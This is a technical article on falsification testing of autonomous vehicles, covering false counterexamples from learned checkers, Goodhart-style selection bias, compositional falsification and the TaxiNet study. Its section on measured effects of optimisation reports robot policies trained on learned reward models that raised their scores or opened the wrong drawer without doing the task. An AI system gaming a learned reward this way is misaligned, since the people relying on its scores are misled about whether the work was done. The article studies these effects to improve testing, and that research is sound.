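Testing a learned predicate on labelled images gives an error rate per image, but an engineer running a falsifier needs to know the share of returned counterexamples that contain no hazard. That share can be far higher than the error rate, because hazards are rare, each run contains many images, and the optimiser favours the runs with the lowest robustness. The worked examples use illustrative inputs and cover only checker errors. Simulator artefacts and scenarios that no system could survive add further spurious counterexamples.

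### Rare hazards

Suppose an engineer draws 100,000 scenarios at random, and 1 in 1,000 contains a hazard. The checker flags 95% of the runs with a hazard and 1% of the safe runs.

| | Runs | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| No hazard | 99,900 | 999 | 98,901 |

Of the 1,094 flags, only 95 are real, or 8.7%. The checker gives the right verdict on 99% of runs, yet more than nine in ten of its flags are false. In general, if p is the share of runs with a hazard, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

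share of flags that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

With these inputs, f matters much more than d. Perfect detection would raise the share from 8.7% to only 9.1%, while a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise it to 49%. A single error rate does not show this difference. Dreossi and colleagues use the standard definition, which is the number of false positives and false negatives divided by the size of the test set. On a test set with equal numbers of hazards and safe runs, this checker would have an error rate of 3%, and the engineer could not predict the 999 false alarms from that figure.

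The share of flags that are real also falls as the car improves. If developers fix most of its faults and hazards become ten times rarer, fewer than 1% of the flags are real, even though the checker hasn't changed. Running more simulations doesn't raise the share, because another 100,000 random runs would add about 95 real flags and 999 false ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes the same point about language models that write programs and try again until a program passes its tests. If the tests sometimes accept a wrong program, more attempts cannot lower the probability that an accepted program is wrong.

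Base rates differ between the conditions in a specification. Of the 1,000 DriveFuzz runs that *Bug2Scenario* analyses, 23 had a collision label and 150 had a red-light label. If those labels were all correct, a learned checker with the rates above would produce about 10 false alarms for each condition. About 69% of its collision flags would be real, compared with 94% of its red-light flags. DriveFuzz looks for failures, so both conditions are probably much rarer in randomly drawn traffic.

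### Many frames in one run

Developers often measure false alarms per frame, but under an "always" specification one bad frame is enough to fail a run. Suppose the network raises a false alarm on 0.1% of frames, independently, and a run lasts 200 frames, or 20 seconds at 10 frames per second. A safe run passes only if none of its 200 frames triggers a false alarm, which has a probability of 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%. The checker therefore flags 18% of safe runs. In the sample of 100,000 runs, about 18,100 flags are false and only 0.5% of all flags are real. To bring the rate per run back down to 1%, the network could raise a false alarm on at most 1 frame in 20,000.

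Requiring several bad frames in a row is much easier than building such a network. In signal temporal logic, the engineer can replace "always (distance ≥ 5)" with

always eventually[0, 0.2 s] (distance ≥ 5)

At every moment, the distance must then be at least 5 metres either immediately or at some point in the next 0.2 seconds. At 10 frames per second, a run fails only if three consecutive frames are bad. With independent errors, this removes nearly all false alarms:

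| Bad frames in a row needed to fail a run | Safe runs flagged, independent errors | Safe runs flagged, errors in bursts of 20 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.00002% | 1% |

In the last column, bad frames still average one in 1,000 but come in bursts of 20, so a safe run has a 1% chance of containing a burst. Bursts cause fewer false alarms to begin with, because the bad frames are concentrated in fewer runs, but requiring three bad frames in a row removes none of those false alarms.

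Bursts are the more realistic assumption, because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) has data on how strongly errors cluster. The researchers rotated and shifted photographs slightly and tested whether standard image classifiers still recognised them. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, the classifier was right 61% of the time after one random change. If its errors were independent, it would be right after each of ten random changes for under 1% of the photographs, but it was for 20%. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, independence would predict about 1%, and the actual figure was 48%.

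Even when errors are independent, the requirement misses brief violations. A car that drives past a pedestrian at 10 metres per second, with 4.9 metres between them at the closest point, is inside the 5-metre limit for 0.2 seconds. At 10 frames per second that is at most two frames, so a three-frame rule would miss the violation.

An engineer can count false alarms over whole safe runs instead of guessing how errors cluster, but this takes a large sample. Even if 300 randomly drawn safe runs produce no false alarm, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate per run is about 1%, the same rate that made nine in ten flags false.

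### Selecting the lowest reading

So far the checker has given only a yes or no, but a falsifier uses a number. Write the robustness that the checker computes, called the reading here, as

m = r + e

where r is the true robustness and e is the checker's error. Suppose that across random scenarios r follows a normal distribution with mean μ = 10 metres and standard deviation σ = 3 metres, so about 1 run in 2,300 contains a hazard. Suppose also that e is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, and independent of r.

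Given a reading m, the probability of a particular true value r is proportional to

exp( −(r − μ)² / 2σ² − (m − r)² / 2τ² )

The first term penalises unusual scenarios and the second penalises large errors. The most probable r is where the derivative of the exponent is zero, that is, where (r − μ)/σ² = (m − r)/τ². Solving for r gives

expected r = μ + k(m − μ), where k = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

The exponent is quadratic in r, so r given m is normally distributed with variance kτ², and its most probable value is also its mean. Statisticians call k a shrinkage factor because it pulls the reading towards the average.

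Suppose the falsifier returns a run with a reading of −2 metres. If the error τ is 3 metres, k is 0.5 and the expected true robustness is 10 − 0.5 × 12 = +4 metres, with a standard deviation of 2.1 metres, so the chance of a hazard is about 3%. If τ is 1 metre, k is 0.9 and the expected true robustness is −0.8 metres, so the same reading gives about an 80% chance of a hazard.

The error averages zero over all scenarios, but not over the scenarios that a search returns. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, gives the general rule that an unbiased estimate becomes biased once someone selects the case with the best estimate. If the engineer draws 1,000 random scenarios with τ at 3 metres and keeps the one with the lowest reading, that reading will average about −3.7 metres and the true robustness about +3.1. Half of the apparent drop from 10 metres is error. The formula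 already allows for this kind of selection, as long as the scenarios were drawn at random and the engineer chose among them by their readings alone.

The formula also assumes that errors do not depend on the true distance. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption. If c is the covariance of r and e, the factor for extreme readings becomes (σ² + c) / (σ² + τ² + 2c). For normal variables, it applies at any reading. Suppose near pedestrians read as nearer than they are and far ones as farther, with a correlation of 0.5 between r and e. With τ at 1 metre, the chance that a reading of −2 metres is a hazard drops from 80% to about 33%. If the network instead pulls all distances towards the average, with a correlation of −0.5, the chance is above 99%.

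### When a deeper violation is better evidence

Testers could ignore shallow violations and investigate only deep ones. Whether this works depends on the tails of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The table gives the chance of a hazard for three kinds of error. In the last column, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 1 metre in 99% of runs. In the other 1%, the network reacts to something that is not a pedestrian, and the reading is equally likely to be anything from −5 to 15 metres.

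| Reading | Normal error, τ = 3 m | Normal error, τ = 1 m | τ = 1 m, with gross errors in 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.9% | 15% | 9% |
| −2 m | 3% | 80% | 13% |
| −5 m | 12% | over 99.9% | 0.4% |

A deeper violation is better evidence of a hazard when errors are normal, but with occasional gross errors, the chance of a hazard rises with depth and then falls sharply. An engineer who investigates only the deepest violations would then find almost only false alarms. Filtering by depth is also limited because distances can't be negative, which makes −5 metres the lowest possible reading for this specification. With τ at 3 metres, even that reading has an 88% chance of being a false alarm.

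With σ and τ both at 3 metres, a reading 12 metres below average could come from a 12-metre error alone, or from a scenario 6 metres closer than average combined with a 6-metre error. Under normal distributions the combination is about 55 times as probable, so a very low reading usually means that the scenario is dangerous as well as badly measured. When gross errors are possible, a 12-metre error is more probable, and it can explain the reading even if the scenario is no closer than average.

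*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves both results for a measure that is the sum of a true value and an independent error. If the error has light tails, the expected true value approaches the limit of its range as the required reading becomes more extreme. If the error has heavy tails and the true value has sufficiently lighter ones, the expected true value returns to its ordinary average. For a falsifier, the second result means that the deepest violations would be no more dangerous, on average, than scenarios drawn at random. A distance error is bounded, so strictly speaking it can't have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues treat a bounded error as heavy-tailed in effect if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

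*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) describes the same rise and fall. When the true value lay between 0 and 1 and the error followed a power law, harder selection first raised the expected true value, then lowered it to what it would have been with no selection. The paper derives a rough limit on how narrowly one can select with such errors. If the measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the true value, selecting less than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. A falsifier that returns one scenario in 1,000 is ten times as selective as that.

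If large errors occur mainly in safe scenes, harder selection can make the results worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has zero mean and the same variance at every true value, but heavier tails where the true value is worse. That difference alone makes selection push the true value without limit in the wrong direction. The equivalent for a falsifier is a network that makes its largest errors on open roads lined with billboards, with no pedestrian near the car. Demanding deeper violations would then lead to safer and safer scenes.

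It isn't clear how often learned predicates have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of language reward models, which rate text, and found them mostly consistent with light tails. But they point out that light tails don't ensure that extreme readings are accurate if the error depends on the true value. In one of their examples, errors occur only in cases whose true value is close to the average, and almost all extreme readings come from those cases, however high the engineer sets the threshold. An image network could easily behave like this, and a small random sample would be unlikely to reveal it.

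### When the search controls the image

The noise model treats the error as a random draw for each scenario. In a simulator, the error is a fixed function of the rendered image, and the optimiser controls much of what the image shows. The optimiser can therefore lower the reading by making the error worse, without making the scene more dangerous.

Suppose the car always stops 10 metres from the pedestrian, so the true robustness is 5 metres. The falsifier varies only the pattern on a background wall, which doesn't affect the braking. If it tries 1,000 patterns and each produces an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 metres, the lowest reading will average about −4.7 metres. The shrinkage formula would give that reading an 11% chance of being a hazard. The real chance is zero, because every scenario in this search is safe. The formula fails because it assumes that the falsifier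 draws dangerous and safe scenes in their usual proportions.

A guided search finds false counterexamples more efficiently than random trials do. Once it finds a pattern that lowers the reading, it tries similar ones, which are likely to cause the same mistake. Removing false alarms one at a time is therefore slow. If an engineer excluded each offending input from later searches, as Kundu and colleagues do, the search could still find a slightly different shade of the same pattern.

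The extreme case is an adversarial example, an image that a person can hardly tell apart from another but that the network classifies differently. An attacker usually finds one by searching over pixel values for the change that most increases the network's error. Such a search is free to change the image without changing the physical scene. The solver used by Xie and colleagues had the same freedom when it returned mostly noise. A falsifier that varies a few scene parameters has much less freedom, but it still has some control over the error whenever a parameter changes the picture more than it changes the danger.

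The same search also moves away from real hazards, much as it does when the checker uses the car's own perception. If a separate network overestimates the distance to a pedestrian in a dark coat by 4 metres, a run with a true robustness of −1 metre is scored at +3, and the optimiser selects a safe run scored at +1 instead. Random sampling would keep drawing dark coats at the usual rate, but the checker would still pass those runs, so finding the hazardous ones would require a separate audit of passed runs.

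An engineer can limit the share of false counterexamples by selecting less aggressively. *Embedded Agency* suggests specifying a trusted distribution, one where the average error is known to be low, and drawing cases from it at random. A Scenic program could define such a distribution. If gross errors occur in 1% of its scenarios, they can make up at most 10% of the tenth with the lowest readings, even if all of them fall there. However, they could fill the lowest thousandth entirely. Selecting less aggressively makes the search slower, and it may miss rare hazards altogether.

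### Measured effects of optimisation

No published experiment seems to compare a learned checker's false-alarm rate during a falsifier's search with its rate under random sampling. Measurements from related problems all suggest that optimisation increases errors.

Engstrom and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, since they tested the same classifiers on random changes and on changes found by search. Their search varied only three parameters, one for rotation and two for shifts, and tried 775 combinations per photograph.

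| Classifier accuracy | CIFAR10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged photographs | 93% | 76% |
| One random change | 61% | 63% |
| Worst of 10 random changes | 20% | 48% |
| Worst of all 775 combinations | 3% | 31% |

On CIFAR10, a classifier mislabelled 39% of photographs when they were changed at random and 97% when a search chose the changes. A more sophisticated method, which followed the slope of the classifier's error for 200 steps, did worse than random trials. It left accuracy at 63% on both collections because it often stopped at a local maximum. A falsifier's optimiser may get stuck in the same way, so a search will not necessarily find the checker's worst mistakes. The percentages do not carry over to false alarms, because these experiments counted any wrong label, whereas a false alarm requires one particular mistake.

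Robot training provides a second comparison, because a robot's control program can learn to produce whatever a learned scoring model rewards. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot to assemble a nut, using a vision-language model to judge success. The rewards rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

A complete failure like that is easy to notice. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found one that is harder to spot. They trained a robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using the scores of a model called Robometer, and trained a control group on the simulator's own record of whether the drawer had opened. They then ran both on a physical robot, with 120 trials each:

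| Training signal | Right drawer opened | Wrong drawer opened instead |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |

In simulation, before training, Robometer gave a random success a higher score than a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was a wrong drawer, which is barely better than guessing. Wrong drawers were only about a sixth of all failures, so they hardly affected the overall figure. An accuracy test would therefore have suggested that Robometer worked, as would the success rate on its own.

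Luo and colleagues explain the result by proposing that training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. Opening the wrong drawer scored well above the usual failure, in which the robot achieved very little. They tested this rule on a cube-stacking task by predicting which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube more often. The rate rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two.

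The size of these effects may not transfer to a falsifier, which picks scenarios instead of training a robot, but an engineer can apply the same rule before starting a search. The engineer draws a few thousand random scenarios, uses the simulator state or human labels to separate hazards from false alarms, and compares the readings of the two groups. A false alarm always has a lower reading than an ordinary safe run, so a search will favour it over most of what it samples. If one type of false alarm, such as posters at close range, also has lower readings than the real hazards, most of the counterexamples will probably be of that type.

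## Splitting the search between perception and control

A falsifier that varies speeds, distances and pictures together runs many simulations of scenarios in which the picture makes no difference. At low speed, a car may stop in time using its radar, whatever its camera network detects. If the car starts too fast and too close, it will crash even with perfect perception. Compositional falsification, which Dreossi and colleagues introduced in 2017 and extended in 2018, first finds the speeds and distances at which perception can change the outcome, then searches for misclassified pictures only within those ranges.

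The method deals with errors in the car's own network, so an engineer has to adapt it before using it with a learned checker.

### The algorithm

The algorithm takes a model of the whole car, including its network, and a specification. One round has eight steps:

1. Build an optimistic model of the car, in which the network's answer is always right.
2. Simulate the optimistic model at many starting speeds and distances, and record where it meets the specification.
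3. Build a pessimistic model, in which the network's answer is always wrong.
4. Record where the pessimistic model meets the specification.
5. Take the scenarios that are safe in the optimistic model and remove those that are also safe in the pessimistic one. The rest are the region of uncertainty.
6. Search this region for pictures that the actual network misclassifies. This step runs only the network, without simulating the car.
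7. Run the full system, with its actual network, on the scenarios that contain those pictures, and keep the runs that violate the specification.
8. Return these runs, together with the scenarios that failed in the optimistic model.

If step 7 finds no violation, the algorithm updates the region and searches again until it runs out of time.

Suppose the car in the running example also has a radar that applies the brakes at 20 metres, whatever the camera network detects. With perfect perception, the car brakes at once. From a speed of v metres per second, it needs v²/10 metres to stop. If it starts 40 metres from the pedestrian and must stay more than 5 metres away, the two models give these results:

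| Starting speed | Optimistic model | Pessimistic model | Can the camera network decide the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | Stops 30 m away | Stops 10 m away | No, the radar is enough |
| 15 m/s | Stops 17.5 m away | Hits the pedestrian | Yes |
| 19 m/s | Stops 3.9 m away | Hits the pedestrian | No, the car is too fast |

At this distance, the region of uncertainty runs from 12.2 to 18.7 metres per second.

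The split can greatly reduce the number of simulations. With 40 speeds, 60 distances, 10 lateral positions and 10 brightness levels, a falsifier that tried every combination would need 240,000 simulations. The two simplified models need 4,800 in total because they ignore lateral position and brightness. Step 6 then needs at most 6,000 pictures, one for each combination of distance, lateral position and brightness, and the full system runs only on the misclassified ones.

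Perception is perfect in the optimistic model, so any failure there comes from either a planning fault or a scenario that no system could survive. But the algorithm returns these failing scenarios without running the actual network, which can prevent a crash by accident, for example by reporting a phantom obstacle that makes the car brake early. An engineer should therefore rerun them on the full system before counting them as counterexamples.

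### Three numbers in place of an image

Step 6 needs pictures whose contents are known. Dreossi and colleagues generated them by placing a car on a desert road and varying three numbers between 0 and 1, which set the car's lateral position, its distance and the brightness of the picture. The point (0, 0, 0) is a dark picture with a nearby car on the left, and (1, 1, 1) is a bright picture with a distant car on the right. Every picture contains a car, so the network is wrong whenever it reports none, and nobody has to label the pictures by hand. For the same reason, these pictures can reveal missed cars but not detections of cars that aren't there.

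Random points tend to leave gaps, so the study used sequences that fill the space more evenly. One of them, the Halton sequence, comes from writing each counting number in a prime base, reversing its digits, and putting them after "0.". In base 2, the number 6 is 110, which becomes 0.011, or 0.375 in decimal. Each dimension uses a different prime.

Dreossi and colleagues tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on 1,000 such pictures and interpolated between the results to map where each network fails. On 300 random pictures, the map disagreed with AlexNet 26 times and with Inception-v3 52 times. These counts measure the map's accuracy, not the networks'. Inception-v3 recognised more of the cars than AlexNet did. AlexNet mostly missed cars in the middle of the road, which suggests that its training data contained few of them. One of Inception-v3's errors was surrounded by correct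 answers.

### The emergency-braking study

The main experiment simulated a car approaching a stationary vehicle, with starting speeds from 0 to 40 miles per hour and starting distances from 0 to 60 metres. A radar gave exact distances up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the braking system relied on the camera and went into a warning mode if the classifier detected an obstacle. The specification required the distance to stay above zero. Since the camera mattered only beyond 30 metres, the search for misclassified pictures could ignore the shorter half of the range.

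Dreossi and colleagues then ran candidates from the region of uncertainty on the full system with AlexNet:

| Speed (mph) | Distance (m) | Robustness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | −24.60 | Crash |
| 27 | 45 | −23.86 | Crash |
| 31 | 56 | −24.38 | Crash |
| 28 | 50 | 9.93 | Safe |
| 24 | 35 | 7.40 | Safe |
| 25 | 45 | 7.67 | Safe |

A scenario in the region fails if the network is wrong throughout the approach, so in the three safe runs the network was probably wrong for only part of it. Alternatively, the edge of the region may be slightly off, since the falsifier estimates it from a finite number of simulations.

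At 25 miles per hour, starting 5 metres further back changed the robustness from −24.60 to 7.67. Robustness alone would have given an optimiser little indication of this jump, which is a good reason to search for the misclassified pictures separately.

Two further tests confirmed that the pictures caused the crashes. In the crash at 27 miles per hour, the obstacle was in the middle of the picture, at a lateral position of 0.5. Moving it to 1.0, where the map predicted a correct answer, raised the robustness from −23.86 to 9.09. In the crash at 31 miles per hour, moving the obstacle to 0.0 raised the robustness from −24.38 to 12.41. The speed, distance and brightness did not change in either test.

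The isolated Inception-v3 error made no difference. It occurred at 4.88 metres, where the braking system uses the radar and ignores the camera. At that distance, the car crashed from every starting speed between 4 and 40 miles per hour, as it did with perfect perception.

That result also shows how crude the simulated car is. To stop from 4 miles per hour within 4.88 metres, a car needs to decelerate at only about 0.33 metres per second squared, which any working brakes can do. The study is good evidence that the method can separate harmful errors from harmless ones, but its crashes are weak evidence of how real cars would behave.

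### Harmless errors in other systems

Errors can be harmless for reasons other than a second sensor. *The missing link* (2021) points out that failing to detect a vehicle may be hazardous nearby and harmless far away. In the braking study, a missed vehicle could be harmless nearby and hazardous far away, because the radar covered the short distances. Which errors matter therefore depends on the rest of the car, so an engineer can't identify them from a list of the network's mistakes alone.

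Whether a perception error causes a crash also depends on how long it lasts. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software drops an object after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. A single misclassified picture would do no harm in this car, so a tool that searches for misclassified pictures must then simulate the whole approach.

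*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Cong and Luong, 2026) measures how often a change in perception affects a driving decision. Cong and Luong ran the same object detector at low and high resolution on 3,376 frames of recorded driving and passed the results to a simple braking controller. The higher resolution changed the controller's score in 273 frames, or 8%.

### Cows in the Udacity simulator

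In a second study, Dreossi and colleagues used a driving simulator from the online school Udacity, in which a car had to brake for cows. They trained a small network on 1,000 road images to classify images as "cow" or "not cow", and it classified 95% of the validation images correctly. The three numbers now stood for the cow's sideways position (up to 4 metres either way), its rotation and the strength of the red colour channel.

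The search found a cluster of misclassified pictures and one isolated error. When Dreossi and colleagues ran simulations with the misclassified pictures, most ended with the car hitting the cow, although they don't give a count. They skipped the optimistic and pessimistic models and tested the errors directly on the full system. This shortcut is reasonable when there are few errors and simulations take little compute, but it doesn't show whether the two models would have predicted which errors were harmless.

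### Adapting the method to a learned checker

In both studies, the specification used true positions. If a network evaluates the specification instead, step 7 can return a run in which only that network was wrong. An engineer can use the same kind of subtraction to find the runs where this is possible.

A checker's errors change the verdict but not the car's path, so one simulation per scenario is enough. The engineer computes two verdicts from the same trace. For the lenient verdict, the engineer sets each of the learned predicate's answers to whatever helps the run pass, and for the strict verdict, to whatever makes it fail. If the two verdicts agree, the network's answers can't affect the result. Otherwise, the run is in the checker's region of uncertainty, where the result depends on those answers.

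One example is the rule "never touch a pedestrian, and stay more than 5 metres from any pedestrian who is about to step into the road". The simulator supplies the distances, and a network predicts from the image whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road.

| Closest distance to a pedestrian | Lenient verdict | Strict verdict | Does the network's answer matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | Pass | Pass | No |
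| 3 m | Pass | Fail | Yes |
| 0 m | Fail | Fail | No |

If the checker flags the run at 3 metres, someone has to confirm the network's judgment about the pedestrian, which isn't necessary if it flags the collision.

Copying the pessimistic model directly and reversing every answer would be a mistake. Suppose the rule is "always more than 5 metres" and a car is too close only in the last two seconds of a run. With every answer reversed, the last two seconds pass but the earlier part fails, so the whole run still fails. The engineer would wrongly conclude that checker errors could not hide this hazard, when the lenient verdict shows that they could.

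The lenient and strict verdicts also cover answers that change from frame to frame, provided the learned predicate appears in the formula only unnegated or only negated. Robustness is computed by taking minimums and maximums, neither of which can fall when one of the values rises, so every mixture of answers gives a result within the two extremes.

If the whole specification is one learned predicate, the two verdicts differ on every run and comparing them is useless. The engineer then needs a limit on the checker's errors. If its distance estimates are never wrong by more than 2 metres, a lowest margin of −3 metres is a real violation, while one of −1 metre could be a false alarm. However, a limit measured on random scenarios may not hold in a search that favours the checker's worst errors.

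The scene parameters can expose those errors because they supply the true label for the checker's network as well as the car's. The engineer can therefore run step 6 on the checker too and set aside the scenes it gets wrong. This does not work for a condition like "drives reasonably", because no scene parameter gives the right answer, so people have to judge those runs.

### Errors that are worse than always being wrong

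The algorithm skips every scenario that is safe in the pessimistic model. This assumes that if the car is safe with a network that is always wrong, it will also be safe with one that is sometimes wrong, which isn't necessarily true.

In the radar example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second stops safely if its camera network never detects the pedestrian. Suppose the software restarts its tracking of an obstacle whenever the network's output changes, and brakes only for obstacles it has tracked for half a second. If the detection flickers on and off several times a second, the car never brakes, and it hits the pedestrian. The car is safe under the pessimistic model, so the algorithm never searches this scenario for misclassified pictures.

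The fatal accident in Tempe is a real case of unstable answers, because the software kept changing the pedestrian's class. According to the US accident investigator NTSB, the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that whenever the system classified her as a vehicle or bicycle, it treated her as travelling in the same direction as the car, in the next lane. The accident doesn't prove that a consistent error would have been safer, since a car that never detected her would not have braked either.

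Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, reproduced this kind of failure in simulation with the driving software Apollo. The car detected a crossing pedestrian in every frame but sometimes lost track and treated the pedestrian as a new object. As the probability of losing track approached 0.5, the software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, and the car did not brake. When the car followed another vehicle, frequent short gaps in detection were less dangerous than rare long ones. The vehicle ahead was always in the car's path, so the software did not have to predict where it would go.

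Whether a perception error counts as a failure also depends on the specification. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that detections alternating between frames caused the brakes to oscillate in 52.4% of runs. A car that never detects an obstacle does not brake for it, so it could satisfy a rule against jerky braking that a car with flickering detections would violate.

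Cong and Luong's results also suggest that better perception doesn't always make driving safer. In one of their frames, the system detected a bus at the higher resolution that it had missed at the lower one, but it wrongly placed the bus in the car's path, and the controller braked hard unnecessarily. Across their test settings, 34% to 62% of the resolution increases that affected the driving score made it worse. They scored single decisions with the rest of the scene held fixed, so the figures don't measure how often a whole drive would have become more dangerous.

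The simplest remedy is to leave out the pessimistic model. Dreossi and colleagues note that the algorithm also works without it, and then treats every scenario that is safe with perfect perception as uncertain. The search takes longer but no longer depends on an assumption about which errors are worst. If it takes too long, an engineer can instead keep the model, add a few more error patterns, such as a detection that switches on and off or one that disappears for a second, and count a scenario as uncertain if any of them leads to a violation.

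### Connecting the picture to the scene

The simplified models measure distance in metres, while the image search uses numbers between 0 and 1. In the braking study, Dreossi and colleagues set the conversion between them by hand. A distance of 40 metres corresponded to 0.2 and 56 metres to 0.28, so 1 corresponded to 200 metres. Only about 150 of the 1,000 evenly spread pictures therefore showed a car between 30 and 60 metres away, where the camera could affect the outcome.

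If the scale is wrong, an error that the search assigns to 40 metres may occur at 50. The algorithm would then simulate an impossible crash or dismiss a possible one. An engineer can check the scale by measuring the width of a car in the pictures. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide should be 45 pixels wide at 40 metres and 36 at 50.

A simulator that draws each camera image from the current scene avoids the problem. Another option is to learn the connection between the scene and the perception system's output from data. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), the falsifier draws random starting states and random latents (numbers that represent variation in the image) and passes both through a learned substitute for the perception system. This finds most of the failures in the experiments, but the substitute is another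 model that can be wrong.

### VerifAI and the taxiing aircraft

VerifAI, from the same research group, kept the short scene description and dropped the two simplified models. Its falsifier runs the whole system every time, with a simulator drawing the images. It also stores the counterexamples in an error table, with one column for each scene parameter, so an engineer can look for what they have in common.

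Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, applied VerifAI to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways offset and heading from a camera on the wing, and a handwritten controller steers. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Many tests started up to 8 metres away from it, so the researchers relaxed the requirement to

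eventually[0, 10 s] always (offset ≤ 1.5 m)

The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. The formula for this requirement used the true offset from the flight simulator. The researchers chose starting positions from which the aircraft could always reach the centreline in time, which ruled out scenarios where no system could meet the requirement.

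Over 4,000 random runs varied the starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. TaxiNet met the requirement in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway entirely in 9.1%. Because failures were this common, there was little need to narrow the search first. Splitting the search is more useful when failures are rare or simulations are slow.

Plots of robustness against each parameter revealed several causes. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along, where another runway crossed and hid the markings. It did badly on clear afternoons too, even though the runway was bright and easy to see. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon. When they repeated the runs with shadows turned off in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. Tyre marks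 on the runway, which they had expected to matter, had a negligible effect.

Fremont and colleagues then reran the counterexamples with the true offset and heading in place of the network's estimates, and every run met the requirement. All the failures were therefore safe in the compositional algorithm's optimistic model. The pessimistic model has no obvious equivalent here, because an estimated offset can be wrong by any amount in either direction, while a classifier that outputs "car" or "no car" can be wrong in only one way. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) offers a replacement by treating the network's output as the true value plus an error and using data to bound that error for each state of the system.

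Retraining the network on more varied images, without increasing their number, raised the success rate to 82%. A version trained on extra images of the runway's start and the intersection reached 86% and left the runway in 0.5% of runs, but it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway.

### Later ways of dividing the problem

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) returns to analysing the parts of a system separately. The tool calculates a lower limit on the probability that a system meets its specification, rather than searching for counterexamples. One test case is a car with emergency braking that measures distance with a radar, a laser and a camera and uses the median of the three readings. The radar is guaranteed to be accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser if there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, at least two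 of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate even if the camera's reading is wrong.

These conditions covered 35% of the scenarios, for which the tool could prove without simulation that the distance was accurate. It spent all its testing time on the other 65%. After eight hours, the lower limit was 94.59%, compared with 91.55% when testing the whole system. In a second test case, with a drone flying along a wall, proofs covered 53% of the scenarios and the limit rose from 99.61% to 99.81%.

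ScenicProver closely resembles the region of uncertainty method, since both reserve simulation for scenarios in which perception might cause a failure. ScenicProver identifies those scenarios from guarantees about the sensors instead of from a pessimistic model, so flickering camera errors do not invalidate its proofs. But the proofs depend on those guarantees, which Vin and colleagues assumed. Their simulated sensors also added errors directly to the true distance, so the study did not test a network on images.

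In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) extended VerifAI by dividing the drive into stretches of road, rather than dividing the car into perception and control. They simulated a driving program 1,000 times on each of four road types, including straight roads and intersections, and combined the results to estimate how it would do on longer routes. A car may enter an intersection faster after a straight road than in a separate test, so they gave more weight to runs that began in a state the previous stretch was likely to produce.

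For a rule against driving slowly for too long, the estimates were within about 5 percentage points of the results from simulating each of seven routes in full. The largest reported error for any rule was nearly 12 points, on a route where the end of one stretch did not match the starting conditions of the next well enough. The method can reduce the work of testing a car on many routes, but it doesn't separate perception errors from planning errors.

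## Searching over modelled perception errors instead of images

In a car with separate software modules, the planner receives a list of objects with their positions, sizes and speeds, not camera images. A falsifier can therefore leave out the images and alter the list directly, by deleting a pedestrian for half a second, shifting a parked van by 30 centimetres or halving the speed of an oncoming car. The always-wrong network in compositional falsification is a crude version of this. More refined searches use only errors that the car's perception software might make.

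If the simulation contains no images, a learned checker can't misclassify them. But the simulation then uses a model of perception errors in place of the car's real perception software, so the falsifier can return a crash caused by an error that the real software would never make.

### Perception error models

A perception error model takes the true state of a scene and returns what the car would perceive. *CoPEM* (2022) writes this as

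perceived scene = true scene + error

and draws the error at random from a distribution that depends on the conditions affecting perception.

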